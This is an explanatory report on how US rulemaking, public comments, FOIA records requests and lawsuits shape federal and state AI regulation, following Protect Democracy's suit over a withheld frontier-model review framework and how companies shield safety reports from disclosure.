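# Records requests, public comments and lawsuits in US fights over AI rules

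## How US agencies make rules on AI and where outsiders can step in

US administrative law governs what federal agencies may do, what steps they must take, and how people can challenge them. Congress usually writes statutes in broad terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details through regulations, which are as binding on companies as statutes. Outsiders can intervene mostly through two laws. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency withholds them. Both laws long predate efforts to regulate artificial intelligence, but trade associations, advocacy groups, AI companies and state governments now use them to fight over what, if anything, the federal government should require of AI developers.

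### An imaginary rule, from statute to court

Suppose a federal agency wants every company that trains a very large AI model to report its safety test results to the government. A 2023 executive order by President Biden similarly required developers of certain models to report on their training, testing and data ownership. It initially covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

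An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, so its lawyers start by looking for a law that allows the rule. They will not find an obvious one for AI. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence since 2017, but by May 2025 they had enacted fewer than 30, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense bills. The Congressional Research Service found that none of the enacted measures created broad power to regulate AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported the same gap in April 2026 in *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026). In a letter on November 19, 2026, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained that the Senate was still "acting too slowly" and asked the next majority leader for a plan that would include outside evaluation of AI systems.

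Agencies rely on older laws to regulate AI. The Biden order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for the national defense. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, uses section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct. Neither law fits AI well. Under section 5, the FTC has a good case against a developer that lies about its safety tests, but a much weaker one against a developer that publishes nothing. Judges also defer less to the agency than they once did, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

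Outsiders can act before any proposal exists. Under section 553(e) of the APA, each agency must give interested people the right to petition it to issue, amend or repeal a rule. A safety group could ask for the testing rule and supply a draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2020) calls this a lesser-known provision of the act. One reason may be that the section, as printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, sets no deadline for the agency to answer.

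**Drafting and White House review.** If the agency decides to go ahead, its staff write a proposal. When the proposal is "significant", they must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks rules against the president's policies. For a rule with large economic effects, the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies, which may object. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), the Trump administration has added a regulatory budget and a "ten-for-one rule", under which an agency that wants a new regulation must find ten old ones to remove. Companies, advocacy groups and members of Congress can ask OIRA for a meeting. A trade association that dislikes a testing rule has good reason to act at this stage,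 because officials can still drop the rule before the public sees it.

To propose a rule, an agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule, give the time and place of any public proceedings, and include either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. The agency also opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, its supporting documents and the comments.

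Anyone may now comment, usually through the website Regulations.gov. The Congressional Research Service puts the typical comment period at 30 days or more, though section 553 sets no minimum. For the testing rule, much of the argument would concern the threshold of 10^26 operations. When Biden issued his order, reportedly no model in use had been trained with that much computing power, but by May 2025 one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed the threshold. A developer might therefore argue that a fixed number will soon cover ordinary products, while a safety group might argue that it misses smaller models with dangerous abilities. Both would also want their evidence in the docket because a court that later reviews the rule will normally look only at the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had before it when it decided.

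The agency must consider the comments and may change the proposed rule. It then publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, along with its answers to the significant comments. With some exceptions, the rule cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. Opponents can use that time to prepare a lawsuit and ask a judge to put the rule on hold.

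**Court review.** Under the APA a person whom an agency's action has harmed can sue, but normally only over final agency action. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from the university's environmental and energy law program, gives the Supreme Court's test from 1997: the agency has finished deciding, and rights or obligations follow from the decision. A developer that must file reports passes easily. The Congressional Research Service lists four grounds on which a court may vacate, or cancel, a rule, and lawyers could try every one of them on the testing rule:

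- The agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. It might have ignored evidence that the required tests do not measure danger.
- It exceeded its statutory authority. The Defense Production Act, a challenger would argue, was never meant for routine oversight of software.
- It violated a constitutional right. Developers might call a duty to report a form of compelled speech, contrary to the First Amendment.
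- It skipped a required procedure, for example by adding a duty to the final rule that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal.

Courts can also compel an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, which gives the safety group a remedy if its petition goes unanswered.

Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a new rule by joint resolution, using fast-track procedures that help most in the Senate. It can also bar an agency from spending money to enforce the rule. Lobbyists who lose at the agency often turn to Congress next.

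A rule that survives all this is hard to remove. An agency must generally use the same procedure to repeal a rule as it used to issue it, so a new administration would have to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons, and it could be sued. Biden's reporting duty had no such protection because it rested on an executive order, and Trump ended it on his first day in office. Supporters and opponents both know that this durability is the best argument for putting a safety requirement through the slow process.

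### Which government actions need public comment

A *binding rule* creates legal duties. The APA requires notice and comment for such rules by default, but the exceptions are wide. Section 553 exempts military and foreign affairs functions and anything that concerns public contracts, grants, loans or benefits. An agency may also skip the process for "good cause", when public comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". These exceptions matter for AI because the government makes a good deal of its AI policy through export controls on chips and through its own purchasing.

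*Guidance* is an agency's account of how it reads the law or plans to use its powers. It includes interpretive rules and policy statements, and agencies can issue it without a comment period. It formally creates no new duties, but a company takes a risk if it ignores guidance from an agency that can sue it.

An agency may still invite comments on guidance, as the FTC (2026) did for a proposed policy statement on AI. Under the statement, an AI company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The FTC also argued that federal law displaces conflicting state AI laws, and named Colorado's. It published the proposal on July 7, 2026, and closed comments 24 days later. In a joint comment with allied groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, asked the commission to withdraw the statement. EFF (2026) argued that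 the statement would make the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate, which would violate the First Amendment and exceed the agency's power under section 5. The groups also objected that the statement was vague enough to let officials put informal pressure on developers.

An *executive order* is an instruction from the president to the agencies. The APA does not require public comment on it. It can apply to private companies only through powers that Congress or the Constitution has already granted, which is why Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act. Most orders work indirectly, through the agencies. For example, the FTC wrote its proposed statement because Trump ordered it to in December 2025.

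A *voluntary framework* is a set of recommended practices. The best known for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The agency had no legal duty to take comments on it, and companies have no general legal duty to follow it, though such documents can gain force in other ways.

The government can also use a request for information to ask for public views without proposing a rule, and it has no duty to answer the comments. The Trump administration reportedly received more than 8,700 comments when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. Commenters whose proposals the White House ignored had no grounds to sue. When an agency proposes a binding rule, however, a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important comment.

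### The players and what they want

Trade associations, which represent companies as a group, usually want few federal duties on AI and a single national standard in place of differing state laws. Individual AI companies mostly want the same, but their interests diverge when a rule burdens some more than others. A developer that already runs expensive safety tests may not mind a rule that requires its rivals to run them too, as long as its own results stay confidential. Advocacy groups such as EFF want to protect the public from AI companies, the government, or both. They rely heavily on records requests because they have no other way to see what happens inside an agency.

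State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce state AI laws and defend them against federal challenges. The Justice Department represents federal agencies when someone sues them. It has also set up an Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, according to the National Law Review.

Most of these players took part in the same dispute in late 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, had opened an inquiry that touched on state and local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI". Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reported that industry groups supported the inquiry. On December 17 the California Attorney General (2025), with counterparts from 21 other states and the District of Columbia, filed comments arguing that the FCC had no authority to override such laws.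 The signers included Tennessee and Utah as well as reliably Democratic states. According to EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and two allied groups made much the same argument a day later. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, called the agency's authority "dubious at best", according to Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, threatened to sue over Trump's December order. The suit would have been his 51st against the administration.

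In that dispute, the industry groups wanted the agency to act, while the state officials and privacy advocates told it that Congress had never given it the power. If the same people faced the imaginary testing rule, many would switch sides, and the trade associations would argue that the agency lacked authority. Each group's support for agency regulation depends on the rule, and each uses the same procedures to block one rule and obtain another.

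Industry might not oppose the testing rule. Trump's December order also told the FCC to look into a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state requirements. A light federal reporting rule that displaced state requirements could suit a trade association well, and the attorneys general might sue to stop it instead.

### Four tools compared

Good public figures on time and cost exist only for records requests. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) covers 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, but the Department of Homeland Security received 60% of them, so the averages are a poor guide to how a request for something like a year of emails on AI policy would go. Such a request would probably go on the slower "complex" track. The backlog of overdue requests grew by 27% that year, to 339,671. The durations below for comments,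 petitions and lawsuits are rough expectations rather than measured averages.

| | Legal deadline | Cost | Usual duration | What it can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Records request** | Agency has 20 working days to respond, up to 30 in unusual circumstances | Low: agencies collected about $1.54 in fees per request processed | Department of Justice: simple requests averaged 49 days; 75% of complex ones took 100 days or less; appeals averaged 94 days | Documents, often with parts blacked out; 47% of processed requests led to a full or partial release |
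| **Comment** | Closing date in the notice, typically at least 30 days after publication | No fee; staff time and perhaps an expert | Months or years until the final rule | Changes to the text, and evidence in the record for a later lawsuit |
| **Petition for a rule** | None in section 553(e) for the agency's answer | No fee; legal drafting | Open-ended; a court can step in if the delay is unreasonable | A new, amended or repealed rule, or a refusal to challenge in court |
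| **Lawsuit** | Generally six years from the final action; some statutes allow only weeks | Highest: a filing fee of a few hundred dollars, then lawyers | Weeks or months for an emergency order; often years with appeals | Cancellation of a rule, or an order to act |

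## Requesting government records on AI policy and suing for them

A records request is the only one of the four tools that works when the government has published nothing. In August 2026, for example, White House officials finished a framework for reviewing frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the limit of current capability, before release. President Trump had ordered it in June, in Executive Order 14409. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model, and "trusted partners" get early access to it. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

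Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked for the text under FOIA and soon sued in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. The complete refusal came 12 weeks after the first letter.

### Wording the request

FOIA covers records that federal agencies already hold. It does not require officials to answer questions, and it does not apply to Congress, the courts or private companies. A requester therefore has to ask for documents and describe them well enough for agency staff to find them.

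On August 7 Protect Democracy sent nearly identical letters to the Office of the National Cyber Director (the White House's cyber policy office), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The letters, collected in Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), asked for the framework's text, participating companies and legal authority. They also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and agencies share information about software flaws.

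Requesters mainly have to choose between breadth and speed. A request for every email on AI policy might turn up something nobody knew to ask for, but it can also match too many records to process quickly. In a 2026 case against two immigration agencies, Customs and Border Protection first found about 1.6 million potentially responsive records. Narrower search terms cut the number to 116,779, according to the judge's *Minute order* (2026), which set a pace of 1,000 pages a month for the agencies. Even if each record were only one page, processing them at that pace would take nearly ten years.

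Protect Democracy also asked for records of how each agency ran its search, including the search terms and the employees whose files it checked. A requester who wants to persuade a judge that a search was inadequate needs to know what the agency did.

Some requests are delayed or closed for more routine reasons. The science office told the group on August 17 that it had to deliver its letter another way, and the group did so on August 25, so the office's response period started 18 days late. According to the Department of Justice, agencies closed 8% of the requests they processed in fiscal year 2025 as improper and 30% because they found no records.

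### Deadlines, expedited processing and fees

In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must decide within 20 business days what it will release and which exemptions it will claim, but can hand over the documents later. The deadline is useful mainly because, if the agency misses it, the requester can sue without first appealing inside the agency.

A requester who cannot wait can ask for expedited processing, which moves the request ahead of others. The agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to grant it. In fiscal 2025 agencies made 77,737 of these decisions, 91% of them on time. The average decision still took 25 days, so some of the late ones must have taken much longer.

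One way to qualify for expedited processing is to be "primarily engaged in disseminating information" and show an urgency to inform the public about federal activity. Protect Democracy's evidence for the first requirement was a newsletter with about 48,000 subscribers and two earlier rulings in its favor on the same point. A trade association or an AI developer would struggle to meet that requirement, because publishing has to be a main activity.

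To decide whether a records request is urgent, courts in Washington consider whether the matter is a current exigency for the public, whether delay would compromise a significant recognized interest, and whether the request concerns federal activity. Requesters' usual mistake is to argue that the subject is important without showing what the public will lose by waiting. Protect Democracy pointed out that legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information were due to expire on September 30, and an administration official had acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. The group also argued that officials applied the framework separately to each new model, so information about it could be out of date within weeks.

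On the tenth day the cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". This is believable, since according to ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026), the office's lawyers help its main FOIA attorneys when needed, and it employs one full-time contract specialist. But the office did not say in its letter whether it would expedite the request. It had given a clear answer to America First Legal, a conservative legal group that asked on December 9, 2025 for records on the Biden administration's misinformation policies. The office refused to expedite that request six days later, and the group had heard nothing more when it sued (America First Legal, 2026).

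The request letter also has to address fees. An agency must waive them if disclosure is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of government and does not mainly serve the requester's commercial interest. News organizations pay only for copying. Protect Democracy asked for both the waiver and the news media rate, and agreed to pay up to $100 if it was refused. A developer looking for material on a competitor is unlikely to get a waiver and may have to pay for search and review time. An agency can easily refuse a waiver if the request doesn't explain who will read the records.

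### Appeal, lawsuit and preliminary injunction

If an agency refuses a request within the legal deadline, the requester normally has to appeal to a more senior official in the same agency before suing. Many people skip the appeal and lose in court without any ruling on the documents. In fiscal 2025, appeals took an average of 44 days at the Department of Homeland Security and 195 at the Department of War. The backlog of appeals more than doubled that year, to 11,652.

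Requesters can also seek mediation from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, which handled 6,061 cases in fiscal 2025 and closed 99% within 90 days, according to OGIS (2026). Mediation probably helps most when the requester and the agency have misunderstood each other about the scope of a request, and least when officials have decided to keep a document secret.

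Under a 2004 ruling by the federal district court in Washington, a requester can challenge a refusal to expedite without first appealing to the agency. Protect Democracy appealed to the cyber office anyway, so the government could not argue that it had skipped that step. The group's brief dates the appeal to August 19, but *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a statement by its counsel, gives August 18.

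On September 1 it sued all four agencies. The 20-business-day limit would not run out until September 4 for three of them, so the claim against those three rested only on the request for expedited processing. The science office had received its proper copy on August 25, so even the ten days for deciding on expedited processing had not passed. An organization with no urgent deadline would do better to wait a week and bring a simpler case.

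In court, the judge decides afresh whether an exemption applies, and the agency must justify its refusal. That usually takes many months, so the group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order at the start of a case. Judges weigh the plaintiff's likelihood of winning, the irreparable harm from waiting, the harm to others and the public interest. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases. It relied on decisions about records that would have lost their value after a particular event. In one, which closely resembles the dispute over the September 30 deadline, a judge ordered the release of data on voting rights enforcement before the Voting Rights Act was due to expire. Others concerned the census, an impeachment trial and congressional hearings on warrantless wiretapping.

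In its proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to make the agencies finish searching by September 15 and hand over all non-exempt records by September 30, with an index of anything they withheld. It added sworn statements from people who said they needed the information, including California state senator Josh Becker. The dates were realistic, but an order to work faster cannot change which exemptions apply, so a plaintiff who wins one may only get a refusal sooner.

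The two sides reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on September 15, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programs. It no longer sought lists of the AI companies that took part or that officials had considered. Narrowing a request this way is often sensible because it removes the agency's best excuse for delay.

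The government answered on October 30, 84 days after the request. Most complex requests take less time than that, so the suit may not have sped up the response much, but it did force the government to explain its response record by record.

### What the government withheld

The government told the group that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt, and that it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The government explained its refusal in a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court decision, in which an agency describes each record it withholds and the exemption it claims. Protect Democracy had demanded an index in its first letter, but agencies do not have to provide one until the dispute is in court.

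Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index online. The breakdown below follows Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on both documents.

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion between the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
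| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model (emails and one Commerce Department letter) | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute shields from disclosure, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that a court would treat as privileged in ordinary litigation. The government claimed the privileges for presidential communications, deliberation before a decision and legal advice.

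Even when the government withholds every record, its index of them can be informative. The index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government said it withheld the messages because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber office, which suggests that the labs propose customers and officials approve them. The index has no entry for the GOLD EAGLE terms, which the group had requested. The government may not have written any down for companies, or the search may have missed them.

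### Testing the exemptions

The national security claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what officials said and did in the summer. Trump's order classified the process for measuring models' cyber abilities and the threshold at which the framework covers a model, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that it did not classify the framework itself. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quoted the remark and stated that the group was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

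The framework is dated July 31. Either what the official said three days later was wrong, or someone classified the document afterwards. The 2009 executive order on classification allows late classification even after a FOIA request has arrived, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. Protect Democracy should therefore press the government on who classified the framework and when. The October letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" is close to the standard for top secret material, which is strange for a document whose contents officials had shared with selected companies.

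The government can fairly reply that an unnamed official's comment to a reporter does not bind it, and that judges usually accept a detailed sworn explanation of why disclosure would be dangerous. The framework might also repeat the classified threshold, but that would justify blacking out only a few lines, and the government withheld all seven pages. Its case for withholding looks plausible for parts of the framework but weak for the whole document.

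**Exemption 3.** The 2015 act exempts cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that others share with the federal government. Under the framework, sharing went the other way, from the government to the companies, and a list of customers is not obviously a threat indicator. A requester can read the statute the agency cites and check whether it is on the Justice Department's list of statutes that courts have accepted.

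If the government wins on this exemption, agencies could withhold even the harmless paragraphs of a record. In a 2026 case about export control records, a judge held that "segregation is not required" for material properly withheld under Exemption 3, according to FOIA Advisor, a website that follows FOIA rulings. The judge also accepted the 2018 export control statute as a ground for withholding, which will matter to anyone who asks the Commerce Department how it controls AI chips or models.

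The Exemption 5 claim is strongest for the draft executive order, which predates the decision and includes an exchange with government lawyers. The framework is a finished document, and the deliberative process privilege does not normally protect a final policy. It is also hard to call a text "internal" after showing it to outsiders, and the cyber office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The government's better argument is the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, though sharing them with companies weakens that argument too.

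Since 2016, an agency must also reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before it can use most exemptions. ONCD reports that it confirms in its response letters that it has considered this. The harm is hard to identify for a voluntary framework that companies have already seen.

The draft order is also the only record the government offered on legal authority. It dates from May, before either program existed. Unless another record turns up, the public still won't know which statute, if any, officials think authorizes the review.

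Judges usually decide FOIA cases by summary judgment, using written submissions and no trial. The agency files its index with sworn declarations, and the requester looks for entries that are too vague, exemptions that do not fit, and places the agency failed to search. Public interest can outweigh the privacy exemptions but does not override Exemptions 1, 3 or 5, so plaintiffs often waste pages arguing how much the public needs the information. It is better to ask the judge to read the documents in private, which would take an afternoon for 60 pages.

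Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported on November 6. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework.

### More requests, fewer staff, and AI on both sides

Protect Democracy had lawyers and a case that attracted national news coverage. Most requesters have neither, and the queue they join grows longer each year. Requests and the backlog reached record highs in fiscal 2025. Over ten years, the number of requests had more than doubled, and so had the average time agencies took to process a simple one, from 23 days. Full-time FOIA staff fell by 14% in a single year, to 4,823. At 25 large agencies the fall was 16%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

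Processing times vary widely between agencies. Commerce and the Treasury, two of the defendants in the Protect Democracy case, took 20 to 30 days on average to handle simple requests, while the Department of Education took 171. Some agencies clear old requests by asking whether people still want the records. In 2025 the Energy Department told people who had filed before October 1, 2024 to confirm by email that they were still interested, according to an item in Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). Someone who misses such a notice can have their request closed after waiting a year.

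A chatbot can draft a records request in minutes, with the right citations and a paragraph on fees, but a government employee still has to search for the records and read them. About four fifths of the past decade's growth in requests came after fiscal 2022, which is consistent with the spread of chatbots. But the Department of Homeland Security accounted for half of the latest increase, and many of its requesters want their own immigration files. The Justice Department does not count requests written with AI, so nobody knows how much they add. Requesters can control the quality of their requests. An agency will put a generated letter that asks for "all records relating to artificial intelligence" on its slow track or send it back for clarification.

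The Departments of Homeland Security, State and Justice and the National Archives have tried AI in FOIA work. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, sorts the possible uses by risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Marshall rates acknowledgment letters, status updates and the removal of duplicates as low risk, and the decisions at the core of FOIA as high risk. The Justice Department has issued no guidance on using AI for FOIA, although members of a federal advisory committee called for it in 2024. Marshall suggests testing whether an AI search tool gets records to people faster.

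A tool that redacts too much would be worse than a slow clerk, because the requester cannot see the mistake. People who receive a heavily redacted file from an agency that uses AI should ask in their appeal whether a person reviewed each redaction.

AI also changes which records exist, because officials now draft and analyze policy with chatbots. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that these prompts count as federal records only some of the time. Agencies that fail to document these exchanges shield their decisions from oversight. One lawsuit already seeks records of how senior military officials use generative AI. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a legal nonprofit, filed it against the Defense Department on behalf of The War Horse, a news organization, and announced it in September in *DDF Sues Department of Defense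 Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

### Other requests and what they won

Records that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through an earlier request, together with press reports, showed that the General Services Administration had taken a central role in bringing AI into agencies and in recommending rules to remove. The group then asked four agencies for the instructions they gave staff on using AI to repeal rules or review public comments, and for the AI systems' inputs and outputs. The agencies acknowledged the requests but sent no records, and the group sued. It has announced no result. If it wins, people who comment on a proposed rule could find out whether an official or a machine read their comments.

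The clearest win in an AI case came earlier, in a suit over a federal advisory commission's records. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt became its chair. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for the commission's records and sued in 2019. The government argued that FOIA did not apply to the commission. In December 2019 a federal judge ruled that it did, and in June 2020 the same judge ruled that the commission also had to open its meetings and papers under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside advice to government. EPIC obtained documents while the commission was still working on its final report, which came out in March 2021. Protect Democracy's lawyers cited the 2019 ruling in their brief.

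The case is a useful model for an advocacy group or trade association that suspects an opponent of writing the government's policy. FOIA doesn't cover a foundation that pays for research or policy fellows, or a company that lobbies an agency, but their emails with the agency are usually agency records. America First Legal's request to the cyber office, for example, sought the office's communications with particular outside groups (Scolinos, 2026). A good request of this kind is filed early and names the organizations, their email domains, a few officials and a period of some months. The deliberative process privilege will probably protect officials' discussions of a draft, but it is much harder to apply to a message from a lobbyist or funder with its own interest in the outcome.

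## Keeping companies' safety information out of public records

Agencies find it hard to withhold a company's lobbying emails but much easier to withhold its safety tests, incident reports and customer lists. Federal officials rely mainly on FOIA's Exemption 4, which they cited among other grounds for withholding the "trusted partner" emails in the Protect Democracy case. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and specifically exempted AI incident reports.

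### What Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that an agency "obtained from a person" and that is "privileged or confidential". FOIA does not define "confidential", and until 2019 many federal courts read it narrowly. Under *National Parks v. Morton*, a 1974 appeals court decision, a company's information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to collect such information or substantially harm the company's competitive position.

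The U.S. Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps from 2005 to 2010. After a trial, a judge found that publishing the figures could do the stores some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered their release. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the harm requirement appeared nowhere in the statute. Information is now confidential at least when it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The dissenters would have required proof of some harm.

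A more lenient test had applied since 1992 to information that companies hand over voluntarily. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an advocacy group sought safety reports that a nuclear industry institute had given the commission on condition that they stay private. The federal appeals court in Washington held that voluntarily submitted information is confidential if its supplier would not ordinarily make that kind of information public. The Supreme Court called this a more traditional reading of "confidential" and saw no good reason to give the word two meanings, so it matters much less now whether a company had a choice about submitting. It could still matter to a company that submits information without a promise of secrecy, because the Court left open whether such information stays confidential.

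Unpublished safety test results that a developer gives an agency under a written promise of confidentiality should easily qualify as exempt from disclosure. So should customer lists, which a Senate committee gave as an example of exempt material in 1965.

A requester can still win. Anything the company has put in a system card, the public report that accompanies a new model, is no longer confidential. The information must also be commercial, and in a 2023 case about suppliers of execution drugs, the appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial merely because its release could hurt a company's business. That ruling may be the best argument for obtaining an account of a safety failure. When an agency tests a model itself, the results do not come from the company, so they may fall outside the exemption except where they repeat what the company told the agency.

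The 2016 rule that agencies must foresee harm from disclosure has restored part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* rejected. The rule did not apply in that case because the newspaper's request predated it. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York applied the rule to Exemption 4 and looked for harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. Courts disagree about how much the rule adds to what agencies must show.

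### Marking, objecting and suing

A company should mark its confidential commercial information when submitting it to a federal agency, before anyone requests the documents. President Reagan's 1987 Executive Order 12600 requires agencies to allow this. The mark does not decide whether the exemption applies, but it gives the company a right to notice before the agency releases the information. Marking every page weakens the company's claim to the few pages it most needs to protect. The company should also ask the agency for a written promise of secrecy, since the exemption may require one under *Argus Leader*.

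If someone requests marked documents and the agency is considering releasing them, it must tell the company and give it a reasonable time to object. If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why and announce a release date, so the company can go to court before then.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot use FOIA to stop an agency from releasing records, because FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Chrysler, a defense contractor, had tried to stop a Pentagon agency from releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Court also held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that punishes federal employees who disclose business secrets without legal authority. A company can sue under the APA, however, and argue that the release is unlawful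 because it would violate the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call this a reverse FOIA suit. Federal courts in Washington, D.C., read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so a company that proves the exemption applies will usually stop the release.

Confidentiality is hard to prove in a reverse suit, in which a company sues to stop an agency from releasing its information. When a requester sues, the judge decides the question afresh, but in a reverse suit the judge normally reviews the agency's decision on the administrative record. The judge may therefore never consider evidence that the company left out of its objection letter. A letter that only calls the documents sensitive is likely to fail. A better one includes a sworn statement from an employee about who inside the company can see the information and which parts are already public.

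A company or its trade association can also join a case that a requester has already brought. *Argus Leader* reached the Supreme Court this way. The Agriculture Department decided not to appeal but alerted the retailers, whose trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, intervened and appealed. The Court allowed the appeal because release would probably cost the association's members some money, and the department had promised to keep the data private unless a court ordered otherwise. An AI trade association could do the same, so no single developer would have to fight publicly to keep its safety record secret.

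### What California and New York exempt

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows it. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The comparison below draws on *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

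| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes to the state** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use of models, normally every three months | The same incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a statement of ownership every two years |
| **Company publishes** | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | The same |
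| **Exempt from the records law** | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, employees' reports of danger or violations | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, copies sent to other government bodies |
| **State publishes** | Anonymized yearly report from January 2027 | Anonymized yearly report from January 2028; a list of large developers that have filed |

In California, the reports "are exempt from the California Public Records Act". In New York, they "are exempt from disclosure under article six of the public officers law", the state's Freedom of Information Law. Neither state requires the company to show that it keeps the information private or that release would do harm, and the exemptions never expire. Other New York businesses have to apply for protection of the records they submit. Reinvent Albany's *Group Memo of Support for A1410* (2026) objects that even the exemptions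 they receive can be blanket and indefinite. It backs a bill that would require businesses to identify the sensitive portions and reapply periodically.

Most safety information never reaches the state. Developers send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments and keep the full versions, which public records laws don't cover. They may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, but neither law requires them to file it with the state.

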